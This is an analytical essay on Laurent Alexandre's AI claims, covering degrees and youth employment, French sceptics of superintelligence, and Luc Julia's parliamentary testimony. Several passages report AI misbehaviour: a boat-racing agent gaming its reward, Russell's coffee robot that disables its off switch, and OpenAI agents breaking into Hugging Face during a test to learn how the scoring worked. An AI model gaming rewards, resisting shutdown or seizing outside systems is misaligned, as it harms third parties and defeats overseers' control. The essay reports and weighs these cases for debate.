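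The essay concludes that people should use AI only after thinking for themselves first. That is sensible advice, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Only 18 people took part in the last session, and it isn't surprising that people forget sentences they didn't write. The researchers also didn't test whether anybody had learned less by the end.

A larger experiment did test this. La Opinión's *Qué vale un título cuando la inteligencia artificial responde por el alumno* describes a 2025 *PNAS* study of nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils learning mathematics in Turkey. Pupils who practised with an unrestricted chatbot and then lost access to it scored about 17% lower on the exam than pupils who had never had one. A chatbot designed to give hints instead of answers largely prevented this harm.

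The Turkish result partly supports Alexandre, since AI can be a reasonable tutor if it is designed to make the pupil do the work. It also supports his critics, because the unrestricted chatbot, which is closer to what a teenager would use at home, left pupils worse off even though they had a school and a teacher as well.

Alexandre and Babeau acknowledge the danger. In their book they write that AI doesn't make people idiots but reveals how ready they are to become idiots, because it thinks in their place. Their answer is effort. The prépa teachers in the debate replied that most people aged eighteen to twenty need constraints, and that hardly anyone has the drive of Leonardo da Vinci, who largely taught himself. One of them, Olivier Sarfati, runs a private prépa, so he has a business to defend. But the book's own remarks about laziness support his case. If phone apps make most people lazy,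 they will need the constraints of a timetable and an exam.

Alara Tascioglu, who teaches at the business school ESCP, thinks a degree should certify judgement now that a machine can supply plausible answers. By judgement she means the ability to make a decision when there is no single right answer, and then defend it. According to La Opinión, she assesses this in a course for 900 to 1,000 second-year students, and assumes they will use AI for everything they can. The students build a working system, test it until it fails, demonstrate it live and justify their recommendations with evidence they collected themselves.

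But Tascioglu's work also gives some support to Alexandre's claim that universities are slow. She analysed 44 contributions to a conference on AI in higher education that ESCP held in Paris in March 2026. Most of those about tools described something already in use, while most of those about teaching treated what to change as an open question.

### LeCun and the company leaders

By 2026, several American technology executives were giving similar advice. Axios' *Tech's new pitch for college* (2026) lists Elon Musk, Alex Karp of the software company Palantir and the investor Peter Thiel among those challenging the four-year degree, some with programmes of their own. David Deming, an economist and dean at Harvard, warned that companies have an interest in training people very narrowly. Someone trained for one firm's needs may struggle to leave it.

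Sam Altman told a gathering of interns that his two years at Stanford had been exactly the right amount of university. But Avvenire's *Università e intelligenza artificiale, perché la ricetta di Sam Altman non convince* (2026) recalls that he had said in 2024 that he could leave because he knew he could go back. An eighteen-year-old who starts a company on Alexandre's advice, without savings or a place at Stanford to return to, is taking a bigger risk than Altman did.

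Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who won the Turing Award, gave the opposite advice in May 2026. He formerly led AI research at Meta and now chairs the company AMI Labs. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, he told young people to go to college and "study things with a long shelf life", such as physics or electrical engineering. Like Alexandre, he thinks some knowledge dates quickly, but he concludes that students should learn the kind that doesn't. He expects AI to increase demand for educated people who can think critically.

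LeCun called the idea that AI will eliminate 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid". He told people to ignore the heads of AI companies, who have an interest in exaggerating the power of their products, and to ask economists about jobs instead. He also said that a small proportion of secondary-school pupils were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction.

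LeCun wasn't answering Alexandre, who runs no AI laboratory and doesn't predict the end of work in the near future. But LeCun thinks the real danger is that people will make life-altering decisions because of exaggerated claims about AI, and skipping university, as Alexandre advises, is such a decision. Alexandre also earns money from books and lectures about the upheaval, though he has less at stake than a company selling the technology. LeCun has a stake too, since AMI Labs is trying to build an alternative to today's leading systems, which he describes as poor at reasoning.

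Press accounts of the interview differ on what LeCun called "extremely destructive". In Axios the phrase refers to fears of extinction. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, applies it to warnings about jobs. Angelo says there is no research on how such warnings affect pupils, but cites a Gallup poll in which 31% of Americans aged 14 to 29 said they were anxious or angry about AI, up from 22% a year earlier. These feelings aren't depression, though, and the poll can't show whether company leaders caused them. LeCun may be right about the pupils, but so far his claim is unsupported.

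LeCun adds that new technologies have historically taken about fifteen years to deliver their productivity gains. Even if AI is no faster, an eighteen-year-old in 2026 will be 33 when those gains arrive, with most of a career still ahead. Babeau similarly says that today's students will still be working in 2060 or 2070. They cannot use employment figures from the 2020s to predict what the labour market will look like then.

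### What has happened to young workers

The best evidence on young workers comes from the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. In their original 2025 study, they used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, a large American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared employment across age groups. They also compared workers within the same firm, so that general job cuts at struggling companies wouldn't distort the result. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations.

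In their August 2026 update, the gap had grown to 19%. According to Avvenire, the gap comes mainly from employers not hiring, and there has been no wave of dismissals. The figure is relative. If employment of young people in less exposed jobs had stayed at 100, it would now be about 81 in the most exposed ones. It doesn't mean that 19% of young people have lost their jobs, and many who weren't hired as programmers will have found other work.

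Better general figures therefore don't refute the study. Angelo reports that 77% of American graduates in the class of 2025 found a job within three months, up from 63.3% a year before, and that unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 fell from 9.2% in September 2025 to 6.4% in March 2026. Because those numbers cover every kind of job, they are evidence against a collapse in work for the young, but they are compatible with a sharp fall in the occupations whose work AI does best.

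Technology companies have cut hiring especially sharply. The investment firm SignalFire, also cited by Avvenire, estimates that large ones now hire about 65% fewer graduates and entry-level workers than in 2019. AI can't be the whole explanation, because these companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose.

The French evidence is thinner. In *La démassification ou le choix de la fatalité*, an article in a Communist Party newspaper, Mongin (2026) says that hiring of first-time *cadres* (managers and professionals) fell by 16% in 2025. She gives no source and doesn't attribute the fall to AI. She also says that 27% of people who finished studying in 2017 were in jobs below their level of qualification in 2023, but ChatGPT can't have put them in those jobs, because they left university years before its release.

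Mongin was replying to Gabriel Attal, a former prime minister, who wants fewer people in higher education. Alexandre and Babeau also think there are too many students. Mongin blames the shortage of skilled jobs, noting that manufacturing accounts for 10.8% of French value added, compared with 19.8% in Germany. If she is right, sending fewer people to university would reduce the number of people qualified for good jobs without changing the number of those jobs.

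The French statistics office, Insee (2026), has published better figures on the value of a degree. They show how many people aged 26 or 27 had a job in 2023, among those who obtained the highest qualification they attempted.

| Highest qualification | In work at 26–27 |
|---|---|
| Engineering or business school | 92% |
| Master's degree | 90% |
| Vocational *baccalauréat* | 87% |
| CAP, a shorter vocational certificate | 83% |
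| General or technological *baccalauréat*, no further study | 77% |

A pupil who passes the general *baccalauréat* and then takes Alexandre's title literally would belong to the group in the bottom row. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of studying, because people who stop at eighteen differ in other ways from those who continue, and some might have struggled even with a degree. Most people in the comparison had also finished studying before ChatGPT existed. But the high figure for the vocational *baccalauréat* suggests that there are good alternatives to university, and that they tend to involve learning a trade.

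The economist Julien Pillot accepts part of the complaint about devalued degrees. In Atlantico's *L’IA n’est même pas encore vraiment là* (2026), he says a French degree still protects against unemployment but no longer guarantees high pay.

### Why fewer junior jobs wouldn't make study useless

The American studies compare young people in different occupations. To find out whether study is still worthwhile, we would have to compare people who studied with similar people who didn't. Suppose that 90% of graduates and 77% of non-graduates have jobs, and that AI then cuts these figures to 80% and 62%. Newspapers would rightly report a crisis in graduate hiring, but the advantage of having a degree would have grown from 13 percentage points to 18.

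That could easily happen. When there are fewer vacancies, employers can be choosier, and filtering by degree is one of the easiest ways to shorten a pile of applications. The self-taught are beginners too, so a firm that no longer needs junior programmers has no obvious reason to hire one who learned from ChatGPT. Students also give up less in wages by staying at university when the job market is bad. Fees matter less in France than in the United States, because most students at French public universities pay only a few hundred euros a year and mainly spend time.

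Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest an explanation of their results that is more favourable to Alexandre. AI may replace the "book-learning" that formal education provides more easily than the practical knowledge picked up at work, which would explain why older workers have kept their jobs. If so, employers will pay less for what a lecture course teaches, as Alexandre and Babeau argue. But a short course wouldn't supply the missing experience either. Young people would still need a first job, and Avvenire asks who will train the experts of 2040 if companies stop giving them one.

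Some evidence also counts against the book's picture of a "cognitive aristocracy". Axios notes that AI may narrow skill gaps, because beginners improve more with it than the best workers do. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found this in an earlier study of about 5,000 customer-service agents. An AI assistant raised productivity by around 15% on average, by about twice as much among less experienced agents, and by very little among the best. If that holds in other jobs, AI would make beginners more useful to employers who still hire them.

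## What the researchers argued, and whether they were answering Alexandre

In 2017, the year Alexandre's Senate talk spread across Facebook, the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia published a book against the idea that machines will one day seize power. Over the next nine years, four other prominent French figures dismissed some version of that idea: the mathematician Cédric Villani, LeCun, the computer scientist Laurence Devillers, and Arthur Mensch, who heads the AI company Mistral. They seem to have been responding mostly to Americans rather than to Alexandre, although he was the loudest French voice on the other side.

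### Ganascia on the singularity

Ganascia trained in engineering and philosophy and chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation. In *Le mythe de la Singularité*, Ganascia (2017) argued that the singularity is a myth presented as a scientific forecast. The people he argues with mostly write in English. Leroux and Larivée (2025), in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, draw heavily on his book and take from it a list of people, none of them French, who imagine an AI beyond anyone's reach: Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, Hugo de Garis, Kevin Warwick, Bill Joy, Nick Bostrom and David Pearce.

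One of Ganascia's arguments is that making computers faster does not make them intelligent. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years, or grown about a thousandfold in twenty years. Believers in the singularity extend this curve until computers outstrip the brain, and they expect intelligence to come with the added computing power. Leroux and Larivée add that this forecast contradicts itself, because it needs the old trend to continue unbroken in order to produce a break in history. They also note that believers disagree widely on the date, with Vernor Vinge predicting 2023 and Kurzweil 2045.

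The contradiction is only apparent. Water heated at a steady rate eventually boils, and a steady trend in computing could also reach a point where its effects change. Later evidence also counts against Leroux and Larivée's claim that greater complexity doesn't create new properties. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had much the same design as GPT-2 (2019) but was more than a hundred times larger, and it could learn simple tasks from a few examples, which GPT-2 did poorly. Still, Ganascia is right that nobody can predict the date of superhuman AI from a chart of transistors.

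He also argued that machines process knowledge without producing any. A program that finds tumours on X-rays, for example, applies what doctors already know. That was a fair description of many systems in early 2017, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, appeared that October.

In a passage on the will, quoted by Kyrou (2018) in *Les imaginaires de l'intelligence artificielle*, Ganascia separates two meanings of "autonomy". A machine is autonomous in the technical sense if it senses, decides and acts without a person stepping in. Philosophers use the word for the ability to choose one's own rules and purposes. In reinforcement learning, the engineer chooses what the machine will maximise and the machine can't change it, so Ganascia concludes that such a machine is autonomous only in the technical sense.

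This is correct, and it rules out the self-aware AI with free will that Alexandre imagines in his book. But a machine can be dangerous without choosing its own purpose. In December 2016, OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing video game. The engineers rewarded it for points, assuming that a high-scoring boat would also finish the race. Instead, the program steered the boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again while crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20% more than human players and never finished the race. The problem was that the program followed the goal the engineers had given it. A very capable machine would be more dangerous if it couldn't revise a badly chosen goal.

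Ganascia's remaining argument is about motives. He compares the technology companies to a *pompier pyromane*, a firefighter who starts fires, because they warn the public about a technology they are building and profit from the alarm. According to Leroux and Larivée, he suggests several explanations for this, including a taste for excess, free publicity and political advantage. The argument has some merit, because a company that warns about its product also advertises how powerful it is and looks responsible. But it can't explain every warning, because Bostrom was an academic with no AI product to sell. The danger could also be real even if the companies warning about it are creating it.

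In La Réserve Magazine's *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?*, an undated interview about the book, Ganascia does worry that digital powers, unlike democratic states, don't have to account for their actions. But he is convinced that people will always keep control over their decisions and the kind of society they want, and he offers little support for this beyond the claim that humans are free. Alexandre answers Ganascia better with his argument to Miailhe about a gradual, voluntary handover of power than with anything he has written about conscious machines.

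### The Villani report

In September 2017 the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Villani, a member of parliament and winner of the Fields Medal, to propose a national strategy for AI. His report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* (Villani, 2018), has more than 200 pages and deals mostly with data, research institutes, jobs, ethics and industry. According to *Sommet sur l’intelligence artificielle* (Cassard, 2019), the public launch took place on 29 March 2018. President Macron and LeCun attended.

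Superhuman AI gets very little space in Villani's report. In the introduction, he writes that new applications feed new stories and fears, among them the omnipotence of AI, "the myth of the Singularity" and transhumanism. He adds that the people who develop AI have largely adopted these ideas and that the field is still centred in Silicon Valley. He worries that Europeans will accept the Californian future as the only one available and turn their countries into "digital colonies". One section is called "How do we keep control?", but it is about how much officials and soldiers should leave to machines when they use predictive policing and autonomous weapons.

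Kyrou points out that the report makes a similar point through fiction. Villani's team included short stories by science-fiction writers. In one, some characters dismiss a "SuperBrain Project" as a useless toy for researchers, while networked AIs help look after an island's ecosystem. Kyrou reads this as inviting Europeans to imagine an AI that suits their environmental ambitions, in opposition to the superintelligence that Silicon Valley's transhumanists dream of.

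Villani had probably heard the opposing case. His mission interviewed Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had been warning for years about machines with badly specified goals. It also interviewed Ganascia, Devillers, LeCun and Luc Julia, who later clashed with Alexandre before parliament. The introduction gives an account of where the fears come from and whose interests they serve, but no argument against Russell. That account may well be accurate, but people in Silicon Valley could have commercial reasons for talking about superhuman AI and still be right that someone will build it.

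Villani admits in the foreword that as a young mathematician in the 1990s he "profoundly underestimated" the impact of AI, and that its progress in the 2010s surprised him. It is therefore odd that he doesn't spend at least a few pages on the possibility that it will surprise him again.

He later gave a fuller reason for doubt, telling Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution, that ChatGPT has no consciousness and no will and is simply a function in the mathematical sense. ChatGPT is a function in that it takes an input and returns an output, but so is AlphaGo, which takes a board position and returns a move. Calling a program a function doesn't help us work out how capable it is or what happens when somebody connects its outputs to a bank account.

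### LeCun on intelligence and domination

LeCun (2019) makes the best-known argument for reassurance in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador for *Scientific American*. They argue that people assume a more intelligent machine would want to rule because they confuse intelligence with ambition. Our ancestors lived in groups in which dominant individuals had more offspring, so evolution gave us a survival instinct and a taste for power along with large brains. AI has had no such history, so it could become extremely intelligent without acquiring any wish to dominate, just as horns alone don't make an animal want to fight.

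The argument that intelligence brings no particular desire is a good reply to Alexandre's story about Sapiens and the Neanderthals, but a much weaker one to Bostrom. He accepts the argument but says that almost any goal would give a machine reason to keep running and gather resources.

Russell answered LeCun that autumn in a discussion on Facebook, using the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose the robot scores one point if it delivers the coffee and zero otherwise, and there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.95. If it can disable the switch without losing points, doing so raises its expected score to 1. A robot that maximises its score will therefore disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death and no goal except delivering coffee.

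LeCun replied that nobody sensible would give a powerful machine such an open-ended goal without safeguards. An easy safeguard in this example is to deduct more than 0.05 points for disabling the switch, so that the robot leaves it alone. But a clever robot might instead lock the kitchen door or persuade the person that the coffee is urgent, and the engineer would have to anticipate every such trick. The disagreement is therefore about engineering. LeCun expects safeguards to keep up with the machines, while Russell thinks a machine that finds more loopholes than its designers can foresee will eventually use one.

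*Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that LeCun took the same line in Paris in June 2023. He called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He said that any AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people wouldn't build a system if they realised it wasn't safe. He compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI with asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers did make jet engines very reliable, but they learned a great deal from engines that failed, and a failed engine doesn't hide its faults from the people testing it.

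In the same talk, LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. He therefore accepts Alexandre's central forecast but disputes its date and its danger. He still disputed the date in April 2026, when he told an audience in the United States that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are not the future of AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he called people hypnotised if they expect such models to lead to superintelligence, but agreed that the models are already superhuman at translation and some programming.

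The incidents of 2026 give Russell's side some support. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In an investigation published that August, METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, as far as it could tell, to understand how the program that scored the test worked. Access to someone else's computers was useful for the task, so the agents didn't need an urge to dominate anyone to seek it.

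Switching off an AI proved less simple than LeCun had suggested. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, and OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It could then move to contain them, but for a week nobody had known there was anything to switch off. These findings are relevant to the claim that machines will seek resources, but they don't show the agents resisting shutdown, and an attack that people discovered and contained falls far short of a takeover.

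### Devillers and Mensch on marketing

Devillers, a professor at Sorbonne University who studies how people interact with machines, has treated talk of superhuman AI as partly a sales pitch since at least 2018. Two days after the launch of the Villani report, she spoke at the Sorbonne round table that April transcribed, where she said that machines lack Spinoza's *conatus*. She also told the audience to pay attention to who was voicing fears about AI. In her view, Stephen Hawking was a pure researcher thinking about a very distant future, whereas Elon Musk was in a race for economic power and could use those fears to raise money.

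By November 2025 she had extended the charge to the whole industry. In DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing*, she says that large companies have invested so heavily in language models that they can't back out. She expects the bubble to burst and some people to look like charlatans. She also argues on technical grounds that these models handle mostly text and don't understand the world or context. She therefore predicts that they will "remain reactive" and be unable to produce a plan of action.

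That prediction was already doubtful when she made it. METR's time horizon for the best models of late 2025 was several hours, and nobody can do a task that long without some sort of plan. Devillers might answer that the models imitate planning without understanding anything. She could be right, but the results would be the same for an employer or a victim of hacking.

She doesn't rule out more powerful machines either. She has hopes for JEPA, LeCun's alternative design, which would learn to predict what happens next in a scene instead of the next word in a sentence. She thinks such a system might chain actions together into something structured, "even intentional", and that the powerful AI of the future will come from this approach. So her scepticism applies mainly to today's chatbots. She also complains that European law treats these chatbots as only a moderate risk, although children have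 killed themselves after using them and some adults become emotionally dependent on them.

In June 2026, Mensch made a narrower version of the commercial accusation against OpenAI and Anthropic, two American rivals of Mistral that were asking governments to regulate AI. According to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), he accused them of "marketing of fear" and said they simply wanted to stop competitors from catching up.

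He has a point, since a company with thousands of employees can absorb the cost of safety paperwork much more easily than a small one. But a law that applied only to the most powerful models would burden the leaders first and might help Mistral. Mensch also has an obvious interest in weaker regulation, so his own test of motives counts against him too. And some of the people raising the alarm gave something up to do it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

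Alexandre could easily agree with Mensch here, having voiced a similar suspicion about people who call for a pause.

### Three signs of an answer to Alexandre

If these researchers were arguing against Alexandre, we would expect to see some of three signs: they name him, they answer a claim that was particularly his, and they do so after he made it. Timing can only rule him out as their target, because he has been speaking publicly for so long that almost everything on the subject comes after something he said.

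Ganascia's *Le mythe de la Singularité* could not have been a reply to Alexandre's best-known book, *La guerre des intelligences*, which came out in October 2017. A French academic archive had recorded Ganascia's book on 27 April. Even Alexandre's Senate talk in January probably came too late to influence a book catalogued three months later. Ganascia could have read Alexandre's columns, or his 2016 book with Besnier, which Lejeune (2017) reviewed for a philosophy journal in *Laurent Alexandre et Jean-Michel Besnier. Les robots font-ils l’amour ?*. But no public exchange between the two men before Ganascia's book has come to light.

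Ganascia's interview with La Réserve Magazine suggests that he had Musk in mind. Asked about implanting extra memory in the brain, he said this was Musk's project and explained Musk's reasoning that people must strengthen their brains to compete with machines. Ganascia thought the project was implausible, because memory is spread through the brain and is much more than storage. He also thought it would be terrifying if it worked, because whoever controlled the device could insert or erase whatever they liked. Alexandre was the obvious French example, since he had been making the same case for stronger brains, but Ganascia didn't mention him.

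The table separates authors who answer Alexandre from those who dispute something he also believes. The first five rows list the sceptical texts above, and the last three list works by people who certainly answered him.

| Author and date | Names Alexandre? | Answers a claim particular to him? | After he made it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganascia, 2017 | Not in the list of opponents taken from the book | No | Before his main book on AI | Shared target |
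| Villani, 2018 | Not where he discusses the singularity | No | Yes | Shared target |
| LeCun, 2019 | No | No | Yes | Shared target |
| Devillers, 2025 | No | No | Yes | Shared target |
| Mensch, 2026 | No sign of it | No | Yes | Neither |
| Besnier, 2016 | Yes | Yes | In the same book | Direct opposition |
| Ezratty, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Direct opposition |
| Testart, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Direct opposition |

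Mensch differs from the other four because he complained that American companies were lobbying for rules that would protect them. Alexandre doesn't run such a company, and the complaint would make just as much sense if he had never written about AI.

Five months after Alexandre's book, the Villani report proposed an "index of good complementarity" to assess whether companies organise work so that machines free people or wear them down. Alexandre's QCIA would rank people instead, so the index is probably not an answer to it, despite the resemblance. The language around the index, about "de-automating" human tasks, recalls the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, whom the mission also interviewed, so if Villani was borrowing from anyone here, it was more likely Stiegler.

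Authors can answer someone without naming him, as the geneticists who wrote to *Le Monde* in 2018 may have done. A professor may also prefer not to give a popular essayist more publicity. The absence of Alexandre's name is therefore fairly weak evidence that these authors were not answering him. The names they do give are better evidence, because someone who avoided Alexandre out of disdain would have no need to discuss Kurzweil's dates or Musk's implants in such detail.

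There is no known statement by LeCun or Villani that names Alexandre either. One may well exist, since both have given many interviews, but a passing remark would hardly show that they developed their arguments to answer him.

### What his direct opponents were arguing about

The critics who did confront Alexandre mostly disagreed with him about something other than superhuman AI. Besnier, a well-known philosopher of technology, was a serious opponent in France before Ganascia's book appeared. He and Alexandre wrote a book together, and in the foreword they call it a quarrel of the kind the ancient Greeks practised for the good of their democracy. Their opening question is whether humans should improve their own species.

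Testart's quarrel with him in 2018 was also about enhancement and what technology does to people. According to Gènéthique, Alexandre conceded that science creates as many problems as it solves but didn't think anyone could stop it. Testart replied that children addicted to tablets were growing up cut off from nature and that civilisation was collapsing. Pièces et main d'œuvre, the Grenoble group that attacked Alexandre by name in its account of a transhumanist conference in 2014, thought that a rich and powerful technological class was already taking over. Both Testart and the group rejected Alexandre because they were more alarmed by technology than he was.

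That leaves Ezratty as the main early example of a digital technology specialist who named Alexandre, quoted one of his figures and disputed it. Ezratty's opposition had limits too. On Opinions Libres, he saw gaping holes in the Villani report, above all on how France could lead an AI industry, but neglect of superhuman AI wasn't his main complaint.

People could also reject the singularity and still agree with Alexandre about jobs. Leroux and Larivée compare belief in the singularity with belief in miracles. Yet they worry that IQs are falling, and they expect only people capable of advanced abstract reasoning to be relatively safe from competition with AI. Alexandre has been telling French audiences much the same since 2017.

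### American targets, an older philosophy and business

French scientists were reassuring the public about AI before Alexandre made it his main subject. In April 2015, de Rosnay (2015), a scientist who advised the head of Paris's science museums, answered warnings from Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates on the website of *L'Obs*. He argued that AI would open new dimensions of the human brain as long as people kept worldwide control of it. At the time, Alexandre was known mainly for his books on cancer and death.

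The 2018 debate at the Sorbonne began with warnings from the same foreigners. The chair read out Hawking's, then named Musk, Gates and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind as others who were worried. Jean Ponce, a specialist in computer vision, said that people were already talking about a singularity in the 1980s and that he saw no scientific evidence that it was any closer than it had been twenty years earlier. Benjamin Bayart, a campaigner for internet freedoms, compared Hawking's warning to saying that we will be outclassed once God comes back to earth. In his view, it could happen, but nothing suggested that it was about to. He thought that the fantasy and the business around AI were drawing attention away from political questions, such as who owns the machines that the public trains for free by labelling pictures online.

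American researchers were saying similar things independently of Alexandre. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu and a Stanford professor, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. French experts could presumably have dismissed the danger in the same way without Alexandre provoking them.

Some of the French arguments are also much older than the present debate. In 1970, when Alexandre was about ten, the philosopher Daniel Andler came to AI in Berkeley through the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, as Andler told Revue Politique et Parlementaire. Dreyfus had discovered phenomenology, a philosophy that starts from lived experience, during a year at the École normale supérieure in Paris, and he used it to criticise the whole project of AI. He argued that people understand the world because they have bodies and live in it, and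 that no list of rules could replace this.

Devillers made a closely related point when she told her Sorbonne audience that we are what we are because we have a body. This tradition helps explain why so many French sceptics talk about consciousness, understanding and will when warned about capable machines. But Dreyfus was attacking programs that followed rules written by hand. Modern systems learn from examples, so his conclusions don't automatically apply to them. The tradition is also unrelated to the accusation that the warnings are marketing.

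Business interests explain that accusation better in some cases than in others. Mensch competes with the companies he accuses. LeCun now has a stake, through AMI Labs, in an alternative to language models, but he had already called the danger ridiculous while he was at Meta, which was spending heavily on those models. His view stayed the same when he changed employers, which suggests that he believes it. Ganascia and Devillers spoke as university researchers and had no rival product to sell. Villani was writing a strategy for a government that wanted a French AI industry, so he had a political reason to present Silicon Valley's vision of the future as only one of several.

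## Alexandre against Luc Julia: two experts before parliament

Alexandre attacks one reassuring expert by name, Luc Julia, an engineer who has been telling the French since 2019 that artificial intelligence doesn't exist. According to Thinkers50's *Luc Julia*, he became chief scientific officer of the carmaker Renault in 2021, after holding senior posts at Samsung and directing Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Members of parliament have consulted both men, and one group of deputies heard Julia and then Alexandre.

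### A hammer or a screwdriver

Julia (2019), in *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas*, written with the novelist Ondine Khayat, traces a misunderstanding about AI to the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where American researchers launched the field under the name "artificial intelligence". The blurb is aimed at readers who fear that wicked robots will take power. ActuIA, which interviewed Julia about the book, reports that he contrasts "Hollywood's" AI with real AI, which he would rather call augmented intelligence. His declared target is therefore AI as films portray it. Alexandre had published his own scenario of a self-aware machine two years earlier, so Julia may have had him in mind too, but there is no good evidence that Julia wrote the book as a reply.

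Julia has hardly changed his mind since. In Zonebourse's *Pour Luc Julia, "l'intelligence artificielle n'existe toujours pas"* (2026), he says people should speak of AIs in the plural, because each system is good in one area, like a hammer or a screwdriver. Machines have beaten people at specialised tasks since 1642, when Pascal's calculator could add faster and more reliably than a person. He calls the idea of an AI that surpasses humans in every field "completely ridiculous".

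The comparison suited the AI of 2019 much better than the AI of 2026, when a single chatbot can translate a contract, write a program and solve a mathematics problem. Julia doubts general systems because they learn from the whole internet, where much of the information is unreliable. This explains why a chatbot might repeat a common mistake, but it doesn't limit how good the machine can become. A company can have a model write a program, run it, and reward the model if the program works, so the model learns from the result even when the information online is wrong.

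Julia is more convincing when he says that these systems don't have human intelligence. In *IA, quo vadis*, Andler and Khamassi (2025) distinguish a synthetic version of something from an ersatz. Synthetic caffeine is the same molecule as the caffeine in coffee, whereas chicory is an ersatz that replaces coffee for some purposes but has a different composition. Synthetic intelligence would have everything that human intelligence has, including consciousness and understanding. An ersatz only has to solve problems, and it can do this better than the original, as machines do at chess and Go. Julia is probably right that nobody has built synthetic human intelligence, but Alexandre's economic argument and Bostrom's argument about control require only a very good ersatz.

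Julia also has an economic objection that bears directly on Alexandre's claim that machine intelligence is becoming nearly free. He says that AI companies are "dumping". They offer their services free or very cheaply to win customers, although every request costs them electricity and equipment, and they cover the losses by raising more money from investors. If he is right, prices are low partly because investors are temporarily subsidising them. An employer who replaced ten translators because the software cost almost nothing might regret it when the price went up.

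But the price would have to rise enormously to save most of those jobs. If an AI does a day's translation for one euro and the true cost is ten, the company selling it loses nine euros, but even at ten the AI would be far cheaper than a translator. The companies could also go bankrupt while their technology stays in use, as happened with many railway companies in the nineteenth century.

### From a "demystified" AI to the Senate in 2025

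Alexandre's Senate talk of January 2017 was part of an inquiry by OPECST, the office that advises both houses of parliament on science and technology. In March the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot published the office's report, whose title calls for an AI that is controlled, useful and "demystified". That last word was not necessarily an answer to Alexandre, since his was one talk among many and the inquiry had begun the year before, when Hawking's and Musk's warnings were already well known in France. His twenty-minute talk probably reached more people outside parliament than the report did.

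Official bodies soon called on Julia as well. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an assembly that advises the government and parliament, questioned him in July 2019 because it was considering its own inquiry into AI, according to CESE's *Questions à Luc Julia* (2019). On 18 June 2025 he went before the Senate's economic affairs committee. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) described him as the designer of Siri.

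That description is generous, because Dag Kittlaus, Adam Cheyer and Tom Gruber founded the company that created Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. Julia had worked with Cheyer on earlier computer assistants in the 1990s and later directed Siri at Apple. He therefore has real experience with the technology, much more than Alexandre. But Siri belongs to an older generation of software than ChatGPT, and having run it doesn't make him an authority on what large language models can do.

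That summer Thibaut Giraud, a doctor of philosophy who runs the YouTube channel Monsieur Phi, published a long video checking Julia's testimony claim by claim. He accused Julia of serious errors and of relying on poor or outdated evidence. He looked for the sources of Julia's claims and compared them with what Julia had said, so viewers could check for themselves.

Julia has often said that ChatGPT gives a relevant answer only 64% of the time. The number seems to come from Yejin Bang and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, who tested the ChatGPT of early 2023 on ten kinds of reasoning and found an average accuracy of 63.41%. That average depends on the questions they chose, so it doesn't measure how often users get a good answer. The same chatbot would have scored far higher on the capitals of Europe and far lower on research mathematics. By June 2025, the version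 they tested was also more than two years old. Quoting the figure as a fact about AI in general is roughly the same mistake that Alexandre makes with machines' IQ scores.

Senators had no easy way to notice. They hear specialists because they don't know the research themselves, and a figure of 64% sounds like a measurement. Julia was as confident as ever in his February 2026 interview, where he called the excitement around AI a "permanent lie" and predicted that economic reality would catch up with the promises. His latest book, *The AI Illusion*, is about why machines aren't creative.

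### The same deputies, a few weeks apart or more

On 7 April 2026 Alexandre and Babeau appeared before an Assemblée nationale mission on how AI is changing education and culture, in a round table with the former education minister Luc Ferry. The mission's report, *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances* (Chudeau and Calvez, 2026), lists in chronological order everyone the mission heard. Julia is third, well before Alexandre and Babeau, so he and Alexandre didn't debate each other.

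In a clip of the hearing that circulated on X, Alexandre told the deputies that France was massively underestimating AI and had to stop denying what the technology could do. He named Julia as someone whose reassurance was out of date. His best example was programming, where he said models such as Claude already outperformed many people.

Alexandre was right about programming, though "many people" is a low standard, since most people can't program at all. The example alone doesn't refute Julia, who accepts that machines can beat us at specialised tasks and could call programming one of them. But the same model can also summarise a court judgment or discuss a diagnosis, which counts against Julia. Alexandre would have done better to give the deputies several unrelated examples from one system.

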